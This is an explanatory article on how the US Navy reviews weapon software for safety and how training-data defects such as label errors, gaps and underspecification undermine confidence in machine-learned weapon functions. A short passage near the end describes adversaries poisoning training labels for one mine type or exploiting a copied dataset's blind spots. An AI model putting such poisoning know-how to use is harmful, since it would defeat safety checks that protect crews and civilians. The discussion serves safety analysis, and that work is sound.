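# "Garbage in, garbage out" in naval ordnance safety: how training data limits confidence in learned weapon functions

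## How naval weapons are reviewed for safety, and what a learned function changes

Naval ordnance means the weapons and explosives that a navy stores, carries and fires, such as missiles, torpedoes, mines and gun ammunition, together with the fuzes and software that control them. Ordnance safety is the engineering work of preventing those weapons from causing accidental death, injury or destruction. Part of that work concerns software, and some newer software contains functions that a machine-learning procedure derived from examples, rather than rules written by an engineer.

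Programmers say "garbage in, garbage out" to mean that a program given bad data returns bad answers. With a learned function, the saying also applies to the training data, which shapes the function itself. A weapon function trained on too few examples, or on the wrong ones, may perform well in the laboratory and badly at sea. In the United States, the Navy's weapon safety reviewers have to address this risk with methods that date from when engineers wrote all of a weapon's software by hand.

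### The Navy's safety authorities

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA) is the Navy's authority on ordnance safety. Its parent command, the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), describes it as an independent field activity that monitors and enforces standards for weapon systems and explosives, including their software. NOSSA does much of its reviewing through the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board (WSESRB). NAVSEA lists three technical panels alongside the board, including one for software.

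According to a 2005 NOSSA briefing, an instruction from the Chief of Naval Operations created the board, and NOSSA provided its chair and secretariat. The briefing's list of other members included the fleet, the Naval Safety Center, the naval aviation command and the Navy's bomb-disposal specialists.

A weapon programme presents safety evidence to the board. The fullest public description of this process covers weapons that more than one service will use, which the WSESRB reviews jointly with one Army board and two Air Force boards. The Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014) requires the programme to deliver a safety data package at least 45 days before the review and a slide summary two weeks before. Programmes can schedule reviews around their main design reviews and ahead of flight or shipboard tests, but at least one review must happen before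 the weapon reaches its users. The boards issue findings, and the officials in charge of the acquisition decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

The Navy calls the facts in such a package objective quality evidence, meaning evidence that rests on measurement, test or observation and that somebody else can verify. It was not clear what that evidence should be for a learned function. Nagy (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior during Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, proposed that it should include measurements of the training data. Bruce Nagy is a research engineer at the Naval Air Warfare Center in China Lake, and NOSSA paid for the work. According to Nagy, NOSSA was concerned that neither the military's usual hazard analysis nor the rules for civil aircraft software would be adequate for learned functions, and the WSESRB had only a limited ability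 to assess them without new guidance and tools.

### How a function learns from examples

In supervised learning, the kind of machine learning that matters most here, a procedure receives examples with the right answers attached and adjusts a function until it reproduces those answers. Suppose that a ship's radar must tell birds from small drones. An engineer collects six past contacts (the numbers are invented):

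| Speed (metres per second) | Height (metres) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80 | bird |
| 15 | 120 | bird |
| 18 | 60 | bird |
| 30 | 150 | drone |
| 35 | 100 | drone |
| 42 | 200 | drone |

The whole table is the *training set*. Each row is an *instance*, or sample. Speed and height are *attributes*, the pieces of information in an instance; many authors call them features. The last column holds the *label*, the answer the function should learn to give. "Bird" and "drone" are the two *classes*, the categories into which the function will sort new contacts.

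A very simple learning procedure tries every possible cut-off on each attribute and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes. No cut-off on height classifies all six examples correctly, because one of the birds flew higher than one of the drones. Any cut-off on speed between 18 and 30 metres per second does, and the procedure uses the midpoint, 24. The learned function then classifies anything faster than that as a drone and anything slower as a bird.

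The cut-off of 24 came from the six training rows, not from anyone's decision, and other rows would have given a different one. If a drone loiters near the ship at 14 metres per second, the function will classify it as a bird, because the training set contained no slow drones. Practical systems use more attributes and far more complex functions, some with millions of adjustable numbers instead of one cut-off, but those numbers also come from training data.

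The radar function stops changing once training ends. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration calls fixed functions like this "Learned AI" and those that keep changing in use "Learning AI". The Navy studies mainly cover fixed functions, though one part of their test case updates itself while it runs.

*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) offers a scoring rule for identifying which functions in a weapon need special treatment. A function gets one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulation results, where an exact physical equation might have worked. It gets another if they built it from a sample smaller than the full population of cases. Any function with at least one point needs special treatment. The radar function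 gets at least one point because its six contacts are only a sample of the birds and drones that exist.

The rule is broad enough to cover even a straight line fitted to a scatter plot, and the engineers who proposed it seem content with that. They ask why a designer who already has every point that will ever occur would fit a line at all. They prefer ordinary code wherever it can do the job.

### The sandbox programme

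Real weapon programmes are secret, so Navy engineers created a fictional one, called the sandbox, to experiment on. Nagy and Sivapragasam say its architecture, code and tests follow research under way at several naval commands.

In the scenario, two identical robots must each deliver a package to the same person. Two pickup trucks carry them part of the way, and they walk the rest. Software called the mission planner has loaded each robot with a route of satellite-navigation waypoints. At a certain distance from the recipient, a switch transfers navigation to an image-recognition network, which searches images from a colour and infrared camera for the recipient's side profile. It may be raining, and the streets are full of people, some of whom look much like the recipient from the side.

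The packages are valuable and hazardous, and the engineers defined delivery to the wrong person as a catastrophic mishap. They also specified that the recipient will not wait for a second package, so a robot that arrives late may find somebody else standing there. The task resembles that of a guided weapon that follows a route of waypoints until a seeker takes over near the end and has to pick out the right target.

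The system uses learned functions throughout. The robots use neural networks (functions made of many layers of simple arithmetic) to recognise the recipient and control their walking. Another network adjusts speed and direction in real time to keep the two in step. The recognition network trains mostly on synthetic images that show the figure against rain, buildings and lighting, plus some real pictures of recipients.

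One learned function in the mission planner uses 17 attributes from sensors and human operators to sort the situation into one of five classes. That class determines which meta-model (a compact statistical summary of many simulation runs) the planner will use. Other algorithms then work out the worst case for each leg of the route and choose suitable robots and paths. The engineers trained versions of this classifier on 15,000 instances, including some that represent failed or silent data sources. Most of the Navy's detailed work on training data concerns this modest function.

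The sandbox is limited as evidence because no robot actually walked, and in May 2021 the team had finished analysing the designs but was still building some of the functions. However, the system is complete enough to put through the military's whole safety procedure.

### From a hazard to a level of rigor

That procedure comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E, or 882E. A mishap is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap. Risk combines how bad the mishap would be with how probable it is.

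For hardware, engineers can often estimate the probability from failure records. The Department of Defense abandoned this approach for software because it judged that the failure probability of a single software function is very hard to determine and cannot be derived from historical data. Software does not wear out as mechanical parts do. 882E therefore replaces probability with the amount of control the software has over dangerous hardware, and the result determines how thoroughly engineers must examine the software. The wrong-recipient mishap illustrates the steps.

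The first step is to rate the severity of the mishap on a four-grade scale. *Catastrophic* covers any mishap that could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. *Critical*, *marginal* and *negligible* cover progressively smaller harms, down to injuries that cause no lost workdays. If a stranger gets hold of a hazardous package, it could kill someone, so the grade is catastrophic.

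Engineers next assign a *software control category*, a number from 1 to 5 in which 1 means the most autonomy. They then look up severity and category together in a matrix to find the *software criticality index*, which also runs from 1 to 5, with 1 the most demanding.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware; nothing can detect a fault and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
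| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a separate person or system must complete; several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, influential | Gives operators safety-related information, with no action needed to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
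| 5, no safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor informs safety decisions | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Categories 2 and 3 also cover some software that only supplies information, where a wrong display could lead to a mishap.

The category depends as much on the rest of the system as on the function itself. If the robot recognises a face in the crowd and hands over the package, and nothing can stop it in time, the function is in category 1, and the index for a catastrophic mishap is 1. Adding an independent device that has enough time to detect a bad match and halt the robot improves the category to 2, but the index stays at 1. The index moves to 2 only when the design reaches category 3, for instance because a human operator has to confirm each delivery and several independent safeguards back up the operator. Software that commands the robot's arms cannot reach category 4, so Nagy and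 Sivapragasam treat category 3 as the best a designer can do with a function of this kind.

The index sets the *level of rigor*, the depth of analysis and testing the software must undergo. At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and then carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 requires all of this except the code analysis. Index 3 also drops the design analysis, index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor testing.

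Nagy and Sivapragasam found that all the steps before this last one work unchanged for learned functions. A wrong delivery is just as lethal whether a programmer or a training procedure caused the error, and the robot's autonomy is just as easy to judge. The difficulties arise in carrying out the tasks.

### What code-level analysis misses

The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) describes how to analyze code. Analysts identify the modules that carry out the dangerous function, then check whether the programmers interpreted the requirements correctly and whether the logic is accurate and no more complicated than necessary. They also check whether the code handles abnormal inputs as well as normal ones, contains unused portions, or does anything unintended.

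Index 1 also calls for modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding form of test coverage in which testers must show that each condition in every branching decision can change the outcome by itself. This is a powerful check on hand-written software because programmers put the software's behaviour in its branches.

The radar function passes the same checks. Its code contains a single decision, whether the speed is above the stored number, and two tests, one on either side of 24, cover it completely. The logic is accurate and simple, there is no unused code, and both tests pass. Yet the function still classifies the loitering drone as a bird. The mistake is in the stored number, which is wrong because of what the six rows left out, so an analyst checking the code would find no error.

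The mismatch is more severe with a neural network. Its code is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and would be the same whether the network had learned to recognise one particular person or a species of fish. There is also no specification to compare the code with. The sandbox engineers used machine learning to recognise a side profile because nobody can write requirements that distinguish that person's profile from a neighbour's.

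Nagy and Sivapragasam consider testing every input possible in theory for some designs and impossible for others, but computing time makes it impractical even for small systems. The sandbox classifier, for example, has 17 attributes. If each could take only ten values, there would be 10<sup>17</sup> combinations, and a computer that checked a million every second would need more than 3,000 years. Testers would also need to know the correct answer for each combination.

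Their broader claim, that current methods cannot analyse a trained system at all, is too strong. One algorithm they trained for the planner is logistic regression, which multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. With 17 attributes and five classes, the model has about 90 numbers, few enough for an engineer to print on one sheet and notice, for example, that a sensor reading pushes the answer in an absurd direction. Code analysis is also still useful for the conventional software around a learned function, where a swapped unit or a corrupted message can do as much damage as a bad model. But the model's numbers don't show which situations were missing from the 15,000 instances, so an engineer has to examine the instances themselves.

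Moving the design to category 3 helps less than the matrix suggests. It removes the duty to analyse the code, but the design must still be analysed, and NOSSA's open questions for the sandbox included what a design analysis could mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works. Category 3 is also hard to reach, because a learned function is often the only part of the system that examines the data, so there is nothing independent to check it against. Nagy and Sivapragasam still recommend lowering autonomy as the most effective measure until better analysis exists.

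A programme that cannot complete the index 1 tasks may still be able to field its weapon, but 882E requires it to record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work, which may be impossible for a learned function, or prepare a formal case for accepting the high risk. A representative of the eventual users has to agree before anyone accepts that risk. Nagy and Sivapragasam wrote that the lack of guidance would prevent certification of such systems, but under the text of the standard it is more likely that a senior official will formally accept a risk that nobody has been able to measure.

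### The state of the standard

The Department of Defense has known about this gap for years. Christopher Green, a safety engineer at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, told a defence industry conference in October 2023 that 882E contained no guidance on machine learning (Green, 2023, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*). He also described a draft successor, MIL-STD-882F, which Air Force Materiel Command had written in January 2021. According to the draft's cover letter, software safety analysis had always assumed deterministic software, and the guidance on machine learning in 882E was "woefully lacking".

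The draft added machine learning to the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors. An "Artificial Intelligence Criticality Index", its accompanying matrix, and the level of rigor for AI were still under development.

The question of whether the department should have its own standard at all then complicated work on the draft. Federal agencies must use commercial standards where practical. In February 2021 the department's standardization officials decided to set up a joint working group to consider whether to revise 882E, cancel it or adopt an industry standard. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the group identified 31 candidates, found one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022. In September 2023 the department amended 882E with Change 1, which added provisions on reducing harm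 to civilians. Hales lists nothing about machine learning in the amendment.

A year later the group had a list of 62 gaps in 882E. According to DeLuca and Vega (2024), the Air Force would prepare 882F in increments, but only if the group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it. 882F appears not to have come out since. The Department of the Air Force (2026), whose materiel command drafts the standard, still cited 882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026.

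Learned functions in naval weapons therefore still go through the 2012 matrix, and a catastrophic hazard in category 1 or 2 still leads to an analysis of code. As Green noted, Navy engineers sponsored by NOSSA have tried to fill the gap by writing fourteen level-of-rigor tasks of their own for AI functions.

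## The "garbage in, garbage out" argument and its premises

The case for measuring training data, as Nagy makes it, applies to learned functions of every kind and not only to weapons. Nagy calls the size and composition of the training set the "principal ingredient" of such a function, and holds that even an exceptional team of data scientists cannot make up for an inadequate one. Set out as premises, the argument is:

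1. Training data fixes what a learned function does.
2. Defects in the data therefore become defects in behaviour.
3. Inspecting the function's internal numbers, or testing its outputs, will not reliably reveal those defects.

Somebody must therefore examine the data itself. Nagy accepts that testing outputs always matters, but writes that it "might provide insights", whereas measuring the inputs directly "will provide facts".

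The saying "garbage in, garbage out" originally referred to sloppy programming rather than training data. The earliest printed use cited in Word Histories' *'garbage in, garbage out'* (2022) is from a November 1957 newspaper article on Army mathematicians. By July 1961, a deputy chief of naval operations was using a version of it, according to a Los Angeles Times quotation reported in Zimmer's *GIGO (1961)* (2005).

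### Why the data does not settle everything

The radar function that distinguishes birds from drones shows a gap in the first premise. Its cut-off is 24 metres per second only because the designer set the learning procedure to take the midpoint of the range of cut-offs that fitted the six contacts. A designer who preferred a cut-off close to the fastest bird's speed might have got 19, and the function would then have classified a contact at 22 metres per second as a drone instead of a bird.

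D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different functions that score equally well on held-out examples from the same source as the training set. In one of their examples, nothing is wrong with the data. They simulated an epidemic with a standard model and tried to recover the model's settings from the early cases. Early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Many pairs of settings give the same growth (0.5 per day with 5 days, say, or 0.4 per day with 10 days), so the early cases are not enough to identify the right pair. Two fits that matched those cases identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

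They found the same problem in full-sized networks. They trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network on the same photographs with the same code, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices during training. On the ordinary test the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated images. In a second experiment, the scores of ten copies of an eye-disease network varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test.

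Nagy could fairly reply that the training data lacked pixelated images and the extra camera, and that adding them would have narrowed the range of functions that training could produce. That is probably right, but no training set covers everything, and where the data doesn't determine the function's behavior, that behavior depends on the seed and the designer's other choices. The first premise is sounder as the claim that data limits what a learned function can turn out to be.

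The problem has persisted since 2020. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) reports that, in medical imaging, variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another. Training several copies and keeping the best is not a reliable fix. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares copies by how often a mathematical proof can guarantee that a small disturbance to the input will not change the answer. For handwritten digits, the copies that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For a set of Mars frost images, the correlation was weak, so a copy that does well on one test set may not do well on another.

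For a weapon, this means that safety evidence applies to only one particular trained function. A programme that retrains on exactly the same data may get a function that behaves differently in unusual conditions, so it would have to repeat its tests.

### When wrong labels cancel out

The second premise is that bad data produces bad behaviour. Wrong labels are the easiest defect to study, because researchers can add them to a clean training set in known amounts. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images of handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still classified more than 90% of a clean test set correctly.

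Their explanation is that random errors point in every direction and roughly cancel out, while the correct labels all point the same way. This cancelling takes a lot of data. With 10 random labels for each correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000. The correct label must also remain the most common one for each kind of image, even if only by a small margin. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later proved a version of this for certain networks in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. If errors fall evenly on all the wrong classes and the error rate stays below a threshold (one half when there are two classes), the network becomes as accurate as any classifier can be, given unlimited data.

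Some simple arithmetic shows why the evenness matters. Suppose a function has to classify sonar contacts as mines or as clutter, meaning rocks and debris that resemble mines. Let *p* be the true probability that a contact with a certain echo is a mine. Analysts preparing the training set wrongly label a share *a* of the mines as clutter, and a share *b* of the clutter as mines. Among training contacts with that echo, the proportion labelled "mine" is then

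*q* = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* + *b*.

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (2023) gives the same formula. Training has only the labels to work from, so with enough data the function learns *q* instead of *p* and reports a mine when *q* is above 50%.

If the two error rates are equal, the formula rearranges to *q* − 0.5 = (1 − 2*a*)(*p* − 0.5). As long as *a* is below one half, *q* is above 50% exactly when *p* is. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) also derives this result. The function's probabilities move closer to 50%, but its decisions stay the same. But if analysts label 30% of the mines as clutter and no clutter as mines, *q* is 0.7*p*, and the function reports a mine only when *p* exceeds 0.5/0.7, or about 71%.

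| True probability of a mine | Learned probability, 30% of both classes mislabelled | Learned probability, 30% of mines labelled clutter |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46%: clutter | 28%: clutter |
| 60% | 54%: mine | 42%: clutter |
| 70% | 58%: mine | 49%: clutter |
| 80% | 62%: mine | 56%: mine |

The training set with fewer wrong labels is the more harmful one, so a reviewer who considers only the percentage of wrong labels would choose the worse set. If one contact in ten is a mine, the one-sided errors affect only 3% of all labels, while errors in both directions affect 30%.

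Engineers who know about the one-sided errors can compensate by lowering the function's decision threshold from 50% to 35%. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) makes the general point that, with the right threshold, a model trained on wrong labels will make the same decisions as one trained on correct labels. But to find that threshold, someone has to check a sample of the labels and estimate the error rates, as the argument's conclusion requires.

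The result for equal errors also holds only at a cut-off of 50%, which a mine-hunter would be unlikely to choose. Missing a mine is far worse than investigating a rock, so a crew might want an alert whenever the chance of a mine exceeds 10%. If 30% of mines in the training data are labelled as rocks and 30% of rocks as mines, the learned probability of a mine never falls below 30%, even for a contact that is certainly a rock. The function would therefore raise an alert for every contact until someone corrected the threshold.

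### How the method of training changes the damage

The arithmetic assumes unlimited data and a function that learns the label proportions exactly. Practical systems have less data, and how engineers train them affects how much harm the label errors do. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection*, using recordings from a coastal radar in China whose target was a steel buoy almost three nautical miles away. They corrupted the training labels in three patterns: purely random errors, errors that were more likely for certain echoes than for others, and errors that depended on the class of object. As a realistic example of class-dependent error, they suggest that analysts might mistake small vessels for buoys but would rarely do so with large ships.

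Networks trained in the two usual ways detected markedly fewer targets as purely random labelling errors increased. Zang and colleagues compared all the networks at the same false-alarm rate, one in 10,000, so a shifted cut-off cannot explain the drop. They attribute it to the networks' capacity to memorise individual wrong labels. Memorising is not always so damaging. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), networks learned to tell cats from dogs with a fifth of the labels assigned at random. With one common training recipe, all five network designs eventually reproduced every random label and still performed close to their best on clean test images.

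Zang and colleagues reduced the damage from wrong labels without correcting any labels. They changed the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise, to one minus the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. With two classes, the penalties for the labels "target" and "clutter" then add up to one. If *L* is a network's average penalty on correct labels and a share *a* of labels is wrong at random, its average penalty on the flawed data is (1 − *a*)*L* + *a*(1 − *L*), or (1 − 2*a*)*L* + *a*. As long as *a* is below one half, the network with the lowest *L* therefore also has the lowest penalty on the flawed data. In the experiments, the new loss consistently beat the usual ones and also beat two existing methods for coping with wrong labels.

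Their mathematical guarantee for class-dependent errors is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a network trained on correct labels could classify every echo without error. They consider this easy for deep networks to achieve. But no network can separate a rock from a mine when both return the same echo, even if it is flexible enough to fit almost any training set. For such contacts, the new loss still favours whichever label is more common, and the 71% cut-off applies again.

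The effect of bad labels also depends on the type of model. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which fragments of virus genomes were randomly mislabelled. The predictions of one simple statistical model hardly changed. Those of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, stayed stable until about 75% of the labels were wrong, while a neural network became erratic at a much lower error rate. A random forest is one of the candidate algorithms for the Navy's sandbox planner, and the robots use neural networks, so the same error rate could be tolerable in one part of that system and dangerous in another.

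Evidence from medicine supports the distinction between random and systematic errors, with some exceptions. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) altered the hand-drawn outlines of heart structures in ultrasound images and trained a network on them. Errors that affected structures at random had surprisingly little effect on performance. Performance fell further when the errors were consistent, for instance when the heart muscle was always labelled as the chamber it surrounds. Yet the network still performed reasonably well with one kind of consistent error, in which the outline always left out part of the chamber. The second premise therefore holds for only some defects, and a reviewer cannot determine which kind a training set has by counting wrong labels.

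### What tests of the finished function can catch

Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, give an example of a single wrong label that could destroy a weapon. The weapon uses radar and image recognition to identify a turn point on its route. The turn point is labelled as 1,500 feet above sea level instead of 1,500 metres. Since 1,500 feet is only about 460 metres, the label is more than a kilometre too low, and Nagy and Miller think the weapon would probably fly into the ground. The turn point has no other labels that could offset the error.

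A test will miss the error if the testers take their reference elevation from the same file that supplied the training label. If they instead simulate the flight over terrain from an independent survey, the simulated weapon will hit a hillside on the first run. The third premise is therefore strongest where the test data shares the mistakes of the training data.

That situation is common enough to worry about. Drawing on labelling work for US defence and intelligence agencies, Cook and Klaw (2025) report in *The Achilles' Heel of AI* that systematic errors in both the training and the validation data can produce misleading evaluations. Klaw's employer, Figure Eight Federal, has a commercial interest in careful labelling, but the mechanism is easy to confirm from the mine example. If the same analysts label the test contacts and again label 30% of the mines as clutter, the evaluation will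 count the function as correct when it misses those mines. Even widely used test data contains mistakes. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), two automated methods followed by a manual check found 459 label errors in the validation set of Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes.

Output tests can, however, reveal more about the training data than Nagy allows. Nagy cites *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) as an example of a test that gives no insight into what a training set contains. *DeepXplore* does support the Navy's doubts about checking code. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code for the networks tested but activated no more than 34% of any network's neurons, its basic computing units. But the paper also includes an experiment in tracing bad training data from a network's outputs.

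Pei and colleagues relabelled 30% of the handwritten 9s in a training set as 1s, then trained one network on the altered set and another on the original. They generated images that the network trained on the original set classified as 9 and the other classified as 1, and searched the training set for the most similar images. This search identified 95.6% of the mislabelled examples. However, the method needs a second network without the same flaw. A weapon programme with a clean training set would train on that set, and two contractors who trained on the same bad labels might produce networks that agree on the wrong answer.

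Other methods find wrong labels by examining the inside of a network, which the third premise also discounts. Islam and colleagues measured how much each training image's gradient, the signal used to adjust the network, varied between rounds of training. When a quarter of the images were given random errors, unusually high variation identified between 86% and 100% of the bad images, depending on the type of error, and wrongly flagged at most 9% of the good ones. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports strong results, also in trials with simulated errors, from a method that finds mislabelled images using the features a trained network extracts.

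Systematic errors are harder to undo this way, because the network that does the checking was trained on them. Islam and colleagues replaced suspect outlines with the network's predictions and measured the overlap with the true outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. The repair raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.87 when consistent boundary errors affected an eighth of the images, but only to 0.54 when they affected half. Methods of this kind also cannot flag examples that were never collected.

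The argument's conclusion still holds despite these objections, because one-sided labelling and errors shared with the test data are reason enough to examine a training set directly. Nagy's contrast between insights and facts is less convincing, because measuring the training set provides facts about that set, while finding out how the function behaves requires a test. The choice of measurement also matters. Nagy's own measurements count how often each attribute occurs, so they would record the mislabelled turn point as present without revealing the error.

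### Bad live input and sabotage

Bad input can degrade a learned function during training or in use, and in either case an accident or an enemy may cause it.

| | In the training data | In the live input |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | An analyst writes feet for metres | A sensor fails or a radio link drops out |
| **Sabotage** | An enemy inserts false examples or changes labels | An enemy uses decoys or jamming |

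Nagy and Miller reproduce a list of 31 root causes of failure in AI systems, most of which a cleaner training set would not remove. Seven of the causes concern the training data, three concern the live data, and four involve an attacker. Others concern the learning algorithm or the human operators.

The distinction affects the remedy. A broken sensor gives one weapon bad data until somebody replaces it, whereas a bad label can affect every weapon that carries the function, and the programme has to retrain the function and review it again. Training can help with some bad live input. The sandbox software discards out-of-bounds readings, and its training set includes instances where backup attributes replace the missing ones. The filter removes impossible values but lets through plausible errors, such as an incorrect elevation of 1,500 feet.

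Good training data can also be corrupted on its way to the weapon. Nagy and Miller imagine a ship's maintenance team downloading new training data for a weapon over a poor connection. The download breaks off several times, the checks on the file go wrong, and the crew wrongly believes the update is complete. Nagy and Miller recommend against updating training data on deployed ships and aircraft for now, and suggest that the Navy consider delivering it on physical storage devices.

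Nagy's paper excludes sabotage on the grounds that safety work on naval weapons has not typically included adversarial attacks. The omission matters because an enemy would choose errors that do not cancel out. Rolnick and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody chooses wrong labels on purpose. A saboteur who wanted ships to fail to detect one type of mine could mislabel only the examples of that type, and the overall error rate would hardly change.

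An enemy may be able to exploit training data without altering it. In Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data*, Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory warns that an adversary with access to the data can work out the function's likely blind spots and design a deception to exploit them. The article also gives an example of deception from 1999, when NATO's infrared sensors mistook Serbian decoys for real targets because pans of warm water gave off heat. Even a training set that passes every check on its labels and proportions can help an enemy who has a copy, so protecting it partly means controlling who can read it.

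## What a training set contains and what it leaves out

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) defines data quality as fitness for the intended purpose, so the same recordings could be good data for one weapon and bad data for another. To apply this definition, engineers split it into properties they can check one at a time. The five that matter most for a weapon are relevance, label accuracy, representativeness, completeness and balance.

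A training set can have some of these properties and lack others. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, imagine a destroyer whose software has repeatedly observed harmless swarms of drones. When a much smaller swarm approaches, the software does not recognise it as a threat, and the drones attack the ship. Suppose those earlier swarms were the only ones in the training set.

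| Property | Meaning | Do the swarm recordings have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data bear on the decision the function must make | Yes: they show real drones near the ship |
| Label accuracy | The labels match the truth | Yes: every swarm labelled harmless was harmless |
| Representativeness | Key characteristics occur in the same proportions as in the operational environment | Yes, until the day of the attack |
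| Completeness | The examples cover all the conditions that engineers can foresee | No: there are no attacks |
| Balance | Each class has about the same number of instances | No: one class is empty |

Simulating attacking swarms until there are as many of them as harmless ones would balance the training set and make it more complete, but the set would no longer be representative, because half of its swarms would be attacks. A training set can be both balanced and representative only if the classes are equally common at sea.

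Completeness is the hardest of the five to check. A navigation database is complete when it contains, for example, every runway in France, but a learned function usually has endless possible inputs, which engineers can only sample. Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, faced this problem with a function that reads railway signals from a camera on a train. They propose tracing the light from the signal to the camera and listing everything along the path that could change the image, such as rain, vibration or the tilt of the track. Asking train drivers would not be enough, because a condition that makes no difference to a driver, such as temperature, may affect a camera. Sonar engineers could do the same for the path of the sound.

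### Seven ways for training data to cause a failure

Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School wrote the list of root causes that Nagy and Miller reproduce. It names seven faults in training data without defining them. The broken download, turn point and swarm examples below come from the Navy papers, and the rest are invented.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Biased data | Analysts keep only the sonar contacts they could identify with certainty, so faint ones are scarce |
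| Incomplete data | Nobody recorded any contacts in winter |
| Corrupted data | A download to a ship breaks off and leaves a damaged file |
| Mislabelled data | A turn point 1,500 metres high has the label 1,500 feet |
| Mis-associated data | A clock runs a minute slow, so each sound recording gets the label of the next vessel to pass |
| No rare examples | The set contains no attacking swarm |
| Unrepresentative data | All the images come from a calm test range, but the weapon will fly over rough seas |

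The causes overlap, since a set without an attacking swarm is also incomplete, but they call for two kinds of check. Corrupted, mislabelled and mis-associated instances are all present in the set, so an inspector with a reliable reference could find them by checking each instance. The other four faults concern data that is absent or scarce, so finding them requires comparing the set with a description of the operational environment.

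### Where the attributes come from

That description includes how information will reach the function in use, which Nagy calls its modality. In Modality 1, the attributes come from several separate sources, such as a radar, a radio link and an operator's keyboard. The sandbox mission planner works this way. In Modality 2, a single source carries many attributes, as when one photograph shows the eyes, nose and mouth of a face. Nagy's Modality 2 also includes a series of images, a set of slices through a solid object, and a single stream that combines data from several sensors. Modality 3 mixes the two, as in a weapon that uses both a camera image and separate readings of speed and position. Nagy considers Modality 3 the hardest to reproduce realistically in training data.

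Any of these sources can fail to provide information, and the Navy studies distinguish *missing* data from *sparse* data. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) gives the example of a sensor that reports a ship moving at 1,000 knots. The software rejects the impossible figure and leaves the field blank, so the speed is missing. If a working radar receives no echo because there is no target, the data are sparse, and the field usually contains a zero.

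The sandbox software recorded silent sources as zeros but treated those zeros as no input, just like the readings it had rejected. This is simple, but it loses the difference between a working radar that detects nothing, which is evidence that the area is empty, and a broken radar, which is no evidence either way. Zero is also an awkward marker for missing input because a ship at anchor has a speed of zero.

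When attributes come from separate sources, one source can fail while another works but has no data, so attributes can be missing in many combinations. If each of the sandbox classifier's 17 attributes can be present or absent, there are 2<sup>17</sup>, or 131,072, possible patterns, almost nine times the number of instances in its training set. Fewer are realistic, because attributes from the same source tend to be missing together, but the developers still had to choose which patterns to include.

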